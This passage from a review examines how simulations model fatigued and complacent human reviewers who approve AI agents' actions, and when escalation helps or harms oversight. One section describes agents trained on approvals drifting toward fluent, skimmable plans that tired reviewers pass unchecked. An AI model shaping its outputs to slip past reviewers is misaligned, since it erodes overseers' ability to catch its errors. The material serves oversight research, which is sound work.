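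The measured declines are smaller. Zhang and colleagues' own comparison with mammogram readers involves a loss of 12 points. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's own analysis of online workers who labelled everyday images also identifies nine whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session, even though all nine had passed the attention checks.

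If the invented operator's cap were 0.11, in line with the radiologists, mean accuracy over 200 decisions would be 0.843 instead of 0.715. But these figures are weak grounds for choosing a cap. The radiologists lost accuracy in clearing healthy cases, which for an approval reviewer would mean rejecting more good proposals, and the comparison is between times of day rather than caseloads. The nine online workers stand out for their large declines, so their results don't show how far a typical person declines. A decline measured over one session shows only how low people had got by the end of it, so it could understate the loss in a much longer run, where the cap matters most.

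The deferral system built by Mou and colleagues does not require them to choose a floor. It learns from whether the expert's recent answers were right, so it can follow a decline or a recovery without assuming a particular curve. They still test it on simulated experts, some of which follow the accuracy curves of real online workers. For the method to work in an approval queue, someone would have to check the operator's decisions afterwards, and that feedback may be late, wrong or missing.

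### One cap or two?

A simulation that includes both fatigue and complacency can limit each penalty separately or limit their sum. Suppose that late in a shift, fatigue would lower the invented operator's accuracy from 0.95 by 0.20, and complacency would lower it by another 0.15. A cap of 0.25 on the sum leaves accuracy at 0.70. Separate caps of 0.25 have no effect here because neither penalty is that large, so accuracy falls to 0.60.

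If the operator then takes a break that halves the fatigue penalty, accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.70 with separate caps. With the joint cap, the sum of the penalties falls from 0.35 to 0.25, which is still at the cap, so accuracy stays at 0.70 and the break appears to have no effect. Reducing the complacency penalty by the same amount would also appear to have no effect. A joint cap can also hide one cause completely. If the fatigue penalty alone reaches 0.25, adding complacency doesn't change accuracy, and a careless reader might conclude that complacency doesn't affect tired people.

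Separate caps, however, can add up to more than the starting accuracy. With two caps of 0.5, this operator's accuracy could fall from 0.95 to −0.05. Multiplying the starting accuracy by the fraction that each effect leaves avoids this. If fatigue removes 20% of the operator's accuracy and complacency removes 15% of what remains, the result is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 0.65. The result can't be negative as long as neither effect removes more than 100%.

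### How nuclear safety analysts keep probabilities below 1

Analysts who estimate human error in nuclear power plants have the same problem in reverse, because their error probabilities can rise above 1. SPAR-H, described in Gertman's *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (2005), multiplies a nominal error probability by factors for eight conditions, such as stress, complexity and training. Boring and Blackman explain that the multipliers typically correspond to nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance. Several bad conditions together can easily produce an impossible probability, such as 2.5 when the nominal probability is 0.01 and the factors multiply to 250.

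Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, give a correction for this. If *N* is the nominal error probability and *F* is the product of the factors,

error probability = *N* × *F* / (*N* × (*F* − 1) + 1).

The formula turns the impossible 2.5 into 2.5/3.49 ≈ 0.72. It works because it multiplies the odds of an error, which can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1. An error probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 250 gives 250 to 99, or 250 errors in every 349 attempts.

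A fatigue model could use the same method. If the invented operator starts at an accuracy of 0.95 and each decision multiplies the odds of an error by 1.02, accuracy is about 0.72 after 100 decisions and 0.27 after 200. Like the cap, this method prevents impossible results, but it lets accuracy keep falling towards zero. A modeller who thinks real operators' accuracy levels off still needs evidence for the level at which it stops falling.

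The correction should also apply across the whole range of probabilities. Whaley and colleagues introduce it for cases in which several adverse factors could push the probability above 1. If an analyst applied it only in those cases, slightly worse conditions could appear to halve the risk. For example, with *N* = 0.01, a product of 99 gives an uncorrected probability of 0.99, while a product of 101 gives a corrected probability of about 0.51.

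SPAR-H does not keep a running count of decisions. It groups fatigue with illness, boredom and distraction under "fitness for duty", and the analyst picks one level for the whole group. An operator who is tired and bored can therefore get the same multiplier as one who is only tired, much as under a joint cap. Whaley and colleagues also warn against counting one influence twice under different headings. Any simulation that derives separate fatigue and complacency penalties from the same count of approvals risks doing this.

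The worst level, "unfit", means that the person cannot do the task at all. A floor of 0.70 rules that out, even for a reviewer who has fallen asleep. SPAR-H does set a minimum error probability, which stops analysts from assuming a nearly perfect operator. That minimum would exclude Turan's rested reviewer, who never misses a dangerous command.

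## How do simulations represent growing reliance on automated approvals?

An operator who accepts a proposal unread has no chance of catching what is wrong with it, however rested the operator is. If *c* is the operator's reliance and *d* the detection rate when the operator does check, then

overall detection = (1 − *c*) × *d*.

If the operator accepts 30% of proposals unread (*c* = 0.3) and catches 80% of the wrong ones they read (*d* = 0.8), they stop 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of wrong proposals. A simulation that instead subtracts 0.3 for reliance and 0.2 for fatigue from a perfect score gives 50%. This is six points too low because subtraction double-counts the wrong proposals that the operator accepted unread and would have missed even if they had read them.

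The two rules also give different values for rest. Suppose a break raises *d* from 0.6 to 0.8. With subtraction, detection rises by 20 percentage points whatever the operator's reliance. With the product, it rises by 14 points at *c* = 0.3 and only 2 points at *c* = 0.9, because rest does little for someone who isn't reading the proposals.

Multiplying the share of proposals the operator reads by the detection rate for those proposals assumes that unread proposals are as likely to be wrong as the rest. If the operator detects 80% of the wrong proposals they read and skips the 30% of proposals that look safest, and those contain only 10% of the wrong ones, overall detection is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If wrong proposals are disguised to look safe, and half of them are in the skipped 30%, overall detection is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

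Skipping proposals also saves effort, so reliance can slow the growth of fatigue. Turan's simulated reviewer, with a capacity of 25 and a queue of 100, stops about 56% of dangerous commands when reading every proposal. If the reviewer reads every other proposal and only those add to the load, the figure falls to about 44% rather than halving to 28%, because the reviewer is much less tired when reading those 50 proposals.

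### Counting approvals

The simplest way to make reliance grow is to add a fixed amount for each accepted proposal, up to a cap. A hypothetical operator's reliance, *c*, might start at 0.05 and rise by 0.005 per acceptance until it reaches 0.5 after 90 acceptances. A variant counts only the current run of successes and returns *c* to 0.05 after a visible failure.

In the model that only counts acceptances, the operator skips checking half the proposals after 90 acceptances, whether the machine is wrong one time in ten or one time in a hundred. To tell whether this is complacency or justified trust, the modeller has to compare the operator's reliance with the machine's true error rate, the effort of checking, and the harm from a missed error.

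Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error takes 50 minutes to repair. The table shows the total time in minutes for 1,000 proposals, ignoring fatigue.

| Operator's policy | Machine wrong 10% of the time | Machine wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Accept half unchecked | 3,500 | 800 |
| Accept everything unchecked | 5,000 | 500 |

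Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 1/(0.8 × 50) = 2.5%, so an operator at *c* = 0.5 is complacent with the first machine and overcautious with the second.

If the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, reliance should rise. Under these assumptions, the best policy switches from checking everything to checking nothing. Detection falls from 80% to zero, but the number of errors that get through also falls, from 20 per thousand to 10. A simulation that reported only the detection rate would make this improvement look like a collapse of oversight. But if a missed error wasted 50 hours rather than 50 minutes, checking would be worthwhile down to an error rate of about 1 in 2,400, so the operator should still check everything at 1%.

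The run-of-successes counter responds only to the machine errors that the operator notices. Naito separates noticed errors from missed ones. Out of *V* outputs with error probability *p* and detection probability *d*, an institution sees *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*). Suppose one machine is wrong 2% of the time and its reviewers catch 90% of the errors, while another is wrong 6% of the time and its reviewers catch 30%. Both produce 18 visible errors per thousand proposals, so a counter that resets on visible failures responds the same way to both, even though the first lets 2 errors through and the second 42.

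### Trust that rises and falls

Lee and Moray's 1992 time-series model computes an operator's current trust from their previous trust, recent task performance and whether a fault has occurred. Previous trust matters because trust reacts gradually. In experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* found that the effect of a fault on trust spread over several trials.

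Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, give a rule that is easy to put into a simulation. It keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones:

- after a success, add *w*ₛ to α;
- after a failure, add *w*_f to β;
- predicted trust = α / (α + β).

The two totals define a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, and predicted trust is its mean. The mean always stays within that range, so the rule needs no cap. Setting *w*_f to zero turns the rule back into a counter, so trust can only rise.

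Guo and Yang use weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure in one illustration. If α and β both start at 100 (an invented starting point), trust is 0.50. A success would raise it to 0.55, and a failure would lower it to 0.40. After 100 successes in a row, trust is about 0.95. A failure would then lower it by only about 0.02, but another success would raise it by only about 0.0004, so it takes a long run of successes to recover from one failure.

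Guo and Yang tested the rule on 39 people who worked with simulated drones that flagged possible threats. They fitted it to each person's first ten trust reports and updated it with every tenth report after that, so the predictions relied partly on the person's own reports. Over 100 trials, the typical error in predicting a person's reported trust was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model. Most people lost more trust after a failure than they gained after a success, but four reported very low trust almost throughout. A simulation that gives every reviewer the average weights would leave out people like these four.

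The rule has a long memory, which makes it a poor guide to a machine that changes. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant, in which case trust settles at

*r w*ₛ / (*r w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*_f),

where *r* is the share of tasks the machine gets right. With weights of 20 and 50, trust settles at 0.78 for a machine that is right 90% of the time and at 0.98 for one that is right 99% of the time. But if the machine moves from 90% to 99% after 1,000 tasks, trust has risen only from 0.78 to 0.80 after another 100. The rule would be just as slow to notice a machine getting worse.

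Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, use a shorter memory:

new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × believed capability + random noise.

With *s* = 0.5, a value taken from an earlier study, trust moves halfway to the operator's belief at each step, so only 3% of the gap is left after five steps. The rule weights successes and failures equally, so trust doesn't fall faster than it rises.

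Belief, in turn, moves towards the machine's true capability at a speed that depends on how clearly the display conveys it. Gao and Lee's operator therefore responds to how good the machine is, unlike the operator in the counter model. The modeller has to decide when the operator can see how well the machine performs. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can judge at any time from automation they can judge only while using it, such as the automatic sorter on a photocopier. An approval queue is often the reverse of the photocopier, because the operator learns whether a proposal was wrong by checking it and learns little from accepting it unread. In Gao and Lee's rule, belief drifts back towards its initial value when no information arrives. A reviewer who starts with a high opinion of the machine and stops checking would therefore drift back towards that opinion, even if the machine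 had become worse.

A simulation also needs a rule for turning trust into reliance. Guo and Yang's trust value predicts what people report on a trust scale, not how many proposals they accept unread. Using it directly as *c* would make an operator with trust of 0.98 and *d* = 0.8 stop only about 2% of wrong proposals. Gao and Lee instead compare trust with the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. Their operator switches to manual control when self-confidence exceeds trust by more than 0.27, and switches back when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same margin. They included the margin because the 24 people in the experiment they modelled, who ran a simulated juice plant, tended to use either automatic or manual control for a whole four-minute trial. The model accounted for between 74% and 79% of the variance in reliance across four conditions. Applied to approvals, the model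 would produce spells of checking everything and spells of checking nothing, with the same average as a steady *c* = 0.5 but long stretches in which no proposals are checked.

Other trust rules differ in which factors change trust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) fitted a linear rule to data from people watching a robot clear a table, and found that trust seemed to fall further after a failure if it had been higher beforehand. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta rule to teams, so a person's trust also changes with the trust teammates report. In a team of reviewers, one person's good experience could then raise everyone's reliance, even if nobody else had checked anything.

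### Looking less often

Attention models represent reliance by how often the operator looks at the machine's output. Wang and Pinto describe a conceptual model in which complacency changes as the operator works with the automation and alters where their attention goes. They also describe SEEV, a model of visual attention developed for aviation, in which salience, effort, expectancy and value determine how much attention a part of a display gets. Of these, expectancy changes as a machine improves, because people look less often where they expect to find nothing.

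A minimal version for an approval queue could be

chance of checking = *eV* / (*eV* + *B*),

where *e* is the error rate the operator expects, *V* is the value of catching an error and *B* is the pull of other work. With invented values of *V* = 50 and *B* = 1, the operator checks 83% of proposals when expecting errors in 10% of them, 33% at 1% and 5% at 0.1%. Doubling the pull of other work cuts the middle figure to 20%, with no change in the machine.

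This assumes that the expected error rate is correct. If the operator instead learns it from experience, catches 80% of errors when checking, and counts every unread proposal as a success, they will underestimate it. They then check less, see fewer errors and lower their estimate again. Checking settles at 75% instead of 83% when the true error rate is 10%, and falls to zero instead of settling at 33% when the true rate is 1%. A few random checks, scored separately, would stop this feedback loop.

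Researchers disagree about whether an operator should check a more reliable machine less often. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked out the best monitoring pattern for people in a flight simulator with one automated task, and concluded that it should be the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to existing data, the model rated people with constant, highly reliable automation as less efficient monitors, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. The approval example differs because checking a proposal takes a minute of someone's time, while glancing at a gauge may take very little.

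### Checking as a choice of effort

The operator may also skip checks because checking isn't worth the time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewer who glances at an AI draft, estimates the risk π that it contains an error, and decides how long to spend on it. Let *K* be the cost of an error that escapes, κ the reviewer's skill at finding errors, and θ the cost of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. Another moment of checking is worthwhile as long as the loss it prevents exceeds θ. The reviewer therefore checks a draft only if

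π > θ / (κ*K*),

and spends a time of (1/κ) × ln(κ*K*π/θ) on it. At that point the remaining risk has fallen exactly to the threshold, so the threshold is also the largest risk that the reviewer ever lets through.

The worked example compares two workloads with the same number of drafts, the second containing more risky ones. Risky drafts take longer to review, and the errors that escape come back as repair work, so the queue grows and the reviewer's time becomes scarcer. θ rises from 0.43 to 1.32, which raises the risk below which the reviewer approves a draft unread from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer therefore does less checking per draft under the second workload, even though more drafts need it. For example, the reviewer spends about half an hour cutting a draft's risk from 30% to 11% under the first workload, but approves the same draft unread under the second.

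Bartolucci and Vivo stress that they assumed no cognitive bias. If a real queue works like this, shortening it will have a large effect and warning reviewers about complacency will have little. In this model, fatigue may also increase reliance. If fatigue halved κ in the first workload and θ stayed the same, the threshold would double to 21%, so a tired reviewer would skip more drafts and catch fewer errors in the ones they read. A simulation that sets *c* and *d* independently leaves out this link.

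Unlike a reviewer who judges the risk correctly, the workers studied in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) misjudge what the AI can do and choose their effort accordingly. The paper also cites an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors may never find out whether the machine is better than they are, partly because they explore too little.

Pay can change how much effort a worker chooses to make, but it becomes less effective as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a worker who chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1. If the AI is wrong with probability *p* and the worker corrects an error with probability *q*(*e*), the final answer is wrong with probability *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). A worker who makes no effort is still right whenever the AI is.

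Suppose the employer pays *R* for each correct answer and the AI is wrong with probability *p*. If *q*(*e*) = *e* and the cost of effort is *e*²/2, the worker's best choice is *e* = *Rp*. To keep effort at 0.5, *R* must be 5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 50 at 1% and 500 at 0.1%. Yin and colleagues prove that, for a worker who cares only about expected pay, any payment linear in accuracy must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate payments based only on accuracy also grow without limit as *p* approaches zero.

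Their result generalises what Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human–AI contracting paradox. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, an organisation may respond by delaying adoption, relying on the AI alone, or even preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Relying on the AI alone is sometimes right, as in the earlier example of the improved machine. The paradox matters most where errors are rare but serious enough that checking is still worthwhile.

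Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors and pay workers a bonus for catching them. A worker's effort then depends on how often the employer plants errors, not on how often the AI makes them. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the same simple forms give *e* = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 at any AI error rate, for an expected bonus of 0.25 per task. The planted errors therefore serve as an incentive as well as a test. The scheme works only if workers can't tell planted errors from real ones, and the model leaves out non-financial reasons to check, such as professional pride.

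### When approvals shape the machine

In all these models the operator adapts to the machine, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the machine may also adapt to the operator. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback and evaluate deployed agents partly by how users behave. An alert reviewer may withhold approval from a doubtful plan, while a tired one may approve it because it reads fluently. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, because reviewers scrutinise these less and approve them more often. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the developer wants correct, well-checked actions but measures approvals.

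Suppose an agent can present its plans in a detailed style or one that is easy to skim, and 10% of the plans are wrong in either style. Reviewers read every detailed plan and catch 80% of the wrong ones, so they approve 92 of every 100 plans, including 2 wrong ones. They read only half of the easily skimmed plans and catch 40% of the wrong ones, so they approve 96 of every 100, including 6 wrong ones. Training on approvals would favour the easily skimmed style, although reviewers approve three times as many wrong plans in that style.

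Mitchell and colleagues want developers to audit approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. They argue that user ratings are not enough to flag outputs that undermine oversight, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable outputs even when these make them less sceptical. In the example, developers could run this audit by seeding errors, since reviewers would catch 80% of them in one style and 40% in the other.

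Mitchell and colleagues argue that there is a "potential" loop in which tired reviewers' approvals change how an agent behaves, but they report no experiment showing this effect. To simulate the loop, a modeller would have to choose how strongly approvals affect later proposals, because Mitchell and colleagues give no estimate.

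## How much of what the simulations find was assumed at the start?

Turan's main finding is that a guard can make a system less safe by sending more actions to a person. Of the 125 actions in the test set, Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as to be blocked. The simulation counts the last two groups, 83 actions in total, as dangerous. Fixed rules score the clear cases for risk, and a language model scores the rest. Turan then raises the guard's threshold in steps. At each setting, the program counts the dangerous actions that get through, whether the guard allows them on its own or the tired reviewer misses them.

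| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangers passing at that rate | Dangers passing if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At an escalation rate of 64%, the reviewer checks 80 of the 125 actions. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops about 48 of the 83 dangers at that rate, but only about 36 when reviewing all 125 actions. Turan calls this pattern an inverted U, because safety rises with the escalation rate and then falls.

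If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would stop all 83 dangers. Turan's separate analysis of the guard leaves fatigue out and treats a missed danger as up to 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so it favours escalating almost everything. The advice to hold back comes entirely from the reviewer model. Turan claims only the shape of the curve, an inverted U, and not the percentages. Turan calls that shape a direct consequence of assuming a reviewer who only gets worse, but that assumption alone isn't enough to produce it.

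### When does more review stop fewer dangers?

Suppose the guard sends *n* cases to the operator. Let *p*_mean be the share of them that are dangerous and *r*_mean the operator's average reliability over the *n* reviews. If the dangerous cases are spread evenly through the queue, the operator stops *n* × *p*_mean × *r*_mean dangerous cases. This is also the total number stopped, because dangerous cases that the guard doesn't send to the operator go through.

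Now the guard lowers its threshold slightly and adds one case, somewhere in the queue, that has a probability *p*_new of being dangerous. The operator stops an average of *p*_new × *r*_mean extra dangers as a result. But the queue is now one review longer, and the extra review at the end takes place at the operator's current reliability, *r*(*n*). That lowers the average reliability by about (*r*_mean − *r*(*n*))/*n*. Since there are *n* × *p*_mean dangers in the queue, the operator misses about *p*_mean × (*r*_mean − *r*(*n*)) more of them. The loss exceeds the gain when

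*r*(*n*) / *r*_mean + *p*_new / *p*_mean < 1.

If reliability never falls, the first term is 1 and extra review cannot reduce the number of dangers stopped. If the added cases are as dangerous as the rest, the second term is 1 and extra review still helps, as long as the operator catches anything. Extra review can therefore reduce the number of dangers stopped only if the operator tires and the added cases are safer than average.

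With a capacity of 25 and a queue of 90, reliability has fallen to 0.2 and averages 0.60, so the first term is 0.34. Extra cases then reduce the number of dangers stopped if they are less than about 66% as dangerous as the average case in the queue. The table gives this limit for other queue lengths.

| Cases in the queue | Reliability at the end | Average reliability | Extra cases do harm if their danger is below this share of the average |
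|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 43% |
| 65 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 73% |
| 90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 66% |
| 180 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 900 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 17% |

Extra review is most likely to do harm when the queue is around 65 cases long, which is where the operator's reliability reaches its minimum. In a short queue the operator has barely started to tire, and in a very long one most reviews already happen at minimum reliability.

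The condition also implies that the inverted U appears only if the guard can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones reasonably well. A guard that scored actions at random would add cases exactly as dangerous as those already in the queue, so escalating everything would be the safest policy however fast the reviewer tired.

Turan's guard seems to manage this over much of its range. The paper doesn't list how many dangers are in the queue at each threshold, but the results for a capacity of 50 allow an estimate. At that capacity, the safest policy sends 90 actions to the reviewer, who stops 78% of all the dangers, or about 65. If the dangers are evenly spread through the queue, an average reliability of 0.82 means it holds about 79 of them. The other 11 actions would be 26% of the safe ones, which matches the false-alarm rate Turan reports for a threshold of 35. The 35 actions outside the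 queue would then include only 4 dangers, so on average they would be about 13% as dangerous as those inside it. That is far below the 66% limit, which would explain why adding them does harm.

### Do the published figures follow from the formula?

At full escalation the guard's scores don't matter, because the reviewer sees all 125 actions. The formula alone should give the share of dangers that pass, if the dangers are evenly spread. It gives 61%, 52% and 36% for the three capacities, while Turan reports 69%, 57% and 39%.

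The order of the actions is a likely reason for the gap, but this is an inference because the paper doesn't state the order. If the harmless actions tend to come early, the reviewer does their best work on those and sees more of the dangerous ones later. For example, if the queue opened with 12 harmless actions and mixed the rest evenly, the reviewer would let through 68%, 57% and 39% of the dangerous actions, each within a point of the published figure. Many other orders would fit about as well.

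Shuffling the order of the actions is probably not enough to explain the eight-point gap, since with a capacity of 10 it typically moves the result by about two points. If the program also decided each catch by a random draw, a single run could be off by another four points or so, which might explain part of the difference. Anyone can check this with the code and data Turan has published.

The order of the actions matters much more than this gap suggests. With a capacity of 25 and every action escalated, the reviewer lets through 37% of the dangerous actions if they all come first and 74% if they all come last. The actions, the guard and the reviewer's formula are the same in both cases.

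### Changing the slope, the floor and the order

The next table keeps the reviewer's capacity at 25 and uses the estimate that a queue of 90 contains 79 of the 83 dangers. Each row changes one setting from the baseline, which is Turan's slope of 0.02 and floor of 0.2 with an even mix of cases.

| Setting changed | Dangers passing with 90 actions reviewed | Dangers passing with all 125 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
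| None | 43% | 52% |
| Slope of 0.01 | 28% | 39% |
| Slope of 0.04 | 52% | 58% |
| Floor of 0.5 | 33% | 35% |
| Floor of 0.7 | 23% | 22% |
| All dangers last | 49% | 74% |
| All dangers first | 38% | 37% |

Halving or doubling the slope changes the percentages considerably, but reviewing everything remains clearly worse. Raising the floor to 0.5 nearly removes the difference. At a floor of 0.7, reviewing everything is slightly safer, even though an exhausted reviewer still misses three dangers in ten. Turan's warning against full escalation therefore depends mainly on the assumed floor.

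Putting the dangers first also removes the harm. Cases added at the end of a queue can't tire the reviewer for earlier ones, so they can only increase the number of dangers stopped, whatever the slope or floor. A guard that sorted waiting cases by risk score could get much of this benefit without limiting escalation. Sorting wouldn't help if a single agent waited for each approval before proposing its next action, because there would never be more than one case to sort. It is more practical when one person reviews the output of many agents.

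The safest escalation rate is less robust than the general shape. *Headroom*, Turan's project page, gives it as 64–72%, but in the formula the reviewer's reliability depends on the number of reviews, not the percentage escalated. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's average reliability over 80 reviews is 0.65. If the agent proposed 1,250 actions and the guard still escalated 64% of them, the reviewer would face 800 cases, and average reliability would be 0.24. A company that adopted the percentage without considering how many reviews it would produce could badly overload its reviewers.

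### Why so many dangers pass

Turan attributes the high share of dangerous actions that get through to a weak guard on a hard test set, but under the formula it seems to come mostly from the reviewer. A perfect guard would send the reviewer exactly the 83 dangerous actions, so their order would no longer matter. The reviewer would still let through 52%, 37% and 14% of them at capacities of 10, 25 and 50, only 4, 5 and 8 percentage points lower than the best results with the real guard.

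Turan describes the danger figures as lower bounds, which would be right if the decline were realistic. But if exhausted reviewers do better than the assumed floor of 0.2, the figures could just as easily be too high, as the rows with higher floors show.

Much of the problem also comes from the test set, in which two-thirds of the actions count as dangerous. Turan deliberately chose difficult cases, and a coding agent's ordinary work would presumably include far fewer dangerous actions. If 20 of 1,000 actions were dangerous and a perfect guard sent only those to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the reviewer would stop all of them.

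Even the count of 83 depends on who labels the actions. Of the three language-model personas that labelled them, the "pragmatic" one considered 87 of the 125 safe, which leaves 38 dangers. A perfect guard using that persona's labels would send the reviewer only those 38. Under the same assumptions about fatigue, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would let through about 5% of them, compared with 37% under Turan's labels.

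It is also unclear whether all 83 actions are dangerous in the ordinary sense. The 52 labelled as needing approval include actions such as deploying to a staging server, which an alert reviewer might approve after a careful look. For these actions, a "catch" has to mean that the reviewer considered the action properly, not that they rejected it. The simulation nevertheless gives them the same weight as the 31 actions that the guard should block. On Turan's own cost scale, allowing an action that needed approval counts only a tenth as much as allowing one that the guard should have blocked.

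### More assumed fatigue, more benefit from tracking it

Zhang and colleagues instead ask how much a deferral policy gains by taking the expert's fatigue into account. They compare their policy, FALCON, with four existing methods that assume the expert's performance is constant. They measure accuracy at every division of labour, from the expert handling every image to the machine handling every image, and take the area under the resulting curve. Multiplied by 100, this area is roughly the average percentage accuracy across those divisions.

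FALCON scores 74.01 on everyday images, against 71.01 for the best of the other methods. Its lead is smaller on mouse-bone images (86.08 against 84.61), emotions (64.40 against 63.26) and colon slides (84.13 against 83.24). The scores vary by only about 0.1 between training runs, but every run uses the same kind of simulated expert, so this consistency can't show whether that expert resembles a person.

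In their experiments with everyday images, Zhang and colleagues also vary how severe the fatigue is. They test each method both after training it on the specific fatigue pattern and after training it only on the general range of patterns.

| Simulated expert | FALCON, trained on this pattern | Best other method | FALCON's lead | Lead without that training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accurate | 79.58 | 78.78 | 0.80 | 2.45 |
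| Normal fatigue | 76.93 | 73.10 | 3.83 | 4.64 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.36 | 67.36 | 5.00 | 4.19 |

When every method trains on the fatigue pattern being simulated, FALCON's lead grows with the amount of fatigue. The machine alone gets about 65% of everyday images right, while the rapidly tiring expert falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps. Because the expert starts well ahead of the machine and finishes well behind it, a policy that ignores the change has to be wrong for part of the session. Switching helps much less if the expert stays above 80%, and Zhang and colleagues observe that sharing the work shows little advantage in that case.

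The results without specific training are a better test, because the policy faces a pattern it didn't train on. The test is still limited, because all the test experts follow the same warm-up-and-sigmoid formula as the training experts, with different numbers in it. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues apply the fatigue curve from Cowley and Gale's mammography readers to the colon slides, and FALCON again performs best. This curve was measured rather than invented, but a formula still generates each of the expert's answers.

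Zhang and colleagues made one comparison that does show something about the method rather than the expert. They gave one of the simpler methods a memory and an estimate of the expert's workload, but kept its ordinary training. These additions improved its results when the machine did most of the work and worsened them when the expert did. FALCON beat it at every division of labour, so FALCON's advantage doesn't come only from tracking the expert's workload. Its training also rewards planning over the whole session, such as saving the expert for later cases.

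Mou and colleagues provide a useful check because their simulated experts don't all get worse. In a test on abusive tweets, they compare a policy that tracks the expert with one that doesn't, under three invented accuracy curves. Tracking adds 1.35 percentage points to accuracy when the expert steadily declines, 1.33 when the expert warms up and then tires, and 0.88 when the expert improves with practice. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on fatigue, only on the expert's accuracy changing in a way that affects whether the expert or the machine should decide. Mou and colleagues built such a change into all three curves, each of which crosses the machine's accuracy at least once. In a separate test on chest X-rays, they exaggerated the changes in the expert's accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart.

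They also replayed the real answers of three online workers, 200 from each, in their original order. Tracking improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last gain is too small to distinguish from chance with so few answers. This is better evidence than an invented curve, because real answers also reflect which images a person finds hard. But the policy had been trained on simulated experts who followed the same workers' accuracy curves, so it already had a rough guide to when each worker would do well. In the simulated version of the test, withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. This suggests that most of the gain came from having the curve in advance, which a company would not have for a new reviewer.

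None of these tests can show that escalation causes fatigue. In the simulations by Mou and colleagues, accuracy depends on a case's position in the sequence, whether or not the expert saw the earlier cases. An expert who has reviewed two of the first 40 images is modelled as being as tired as one who has reviewed all 40. Holding cases back can therefore avoid the expert's bad periods but can't prevent them, whereas in the models of Turan and of Zhang and colleagues it can prevent them.

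### Limits on escalation without fatigue

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, assume that human reviewers are perfect but still find a reason to limit escalation. In their model, cases wait in a queue for a fixed team, so escalating one delays everything behind it, and the model penalizes every minute of waiting. They show that the best policy is to escalate only cases above a risk cutoff, which rises as the backlog grows.

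The condition derived earlier implies that if perfect reviewers get to every case, extra escalation can never reduce the number of dangers they stop. In Wang and Rachev's model, the harm is delay. They also show that no cutoff will work if the cases too risky to automate arrive faster than the team can handle them, because either the queue grows without limit or the machine has to decide cases that it shouldn't.

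The paper's simulation of content moderation puts the average cost at 26.05 for the best policy, 27.00 for one that responds to the backlog but not to changes in the machine's reliability, and 58.37 for a fixed cutoff. The last figure is doubtful. The fixed-cutoff policy averaged only 0.22 cases in the human queue, so it hardly used its reviewers. The paper's stated costs imply about 64 per minute with no human review at all, and about 23 per minute with a fixed cutoff at a risk score of 0.3, which is lower than the figure for any of the three reported policies. The large improvement over a fixed cutoff may therefore come from a badly chosen cutoff. The proof that the best cutoff rises with the backlog doesn't rely on these numbers.

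Bartolucci and Vivo's model has a limit on useful escalation for yet another reason, which is that reviewers check less when a long queue makes their time more valuable. So the conclusion that escalating everything can be a mistake doesn't depend on fatigue, but the remedy does. A break could help tired reviewers, whereas in Wang and Rachev's model it would only lengthen the queue, and the remedy is more reviewers or fewer cases.

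Wang and Rachev name fatigue as the main thing to add, and suggest making reviewers slower or less accurate as the backlog grows. In the rules used by Turan and by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy depends instead on the cases a person has already finished. A reviewer who has just cleared 300 cases and has none waiting would be fresh under Wang and Rachev's proposal but exhausted under Turan's formula.

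## Do people really become less accurate as they go on?

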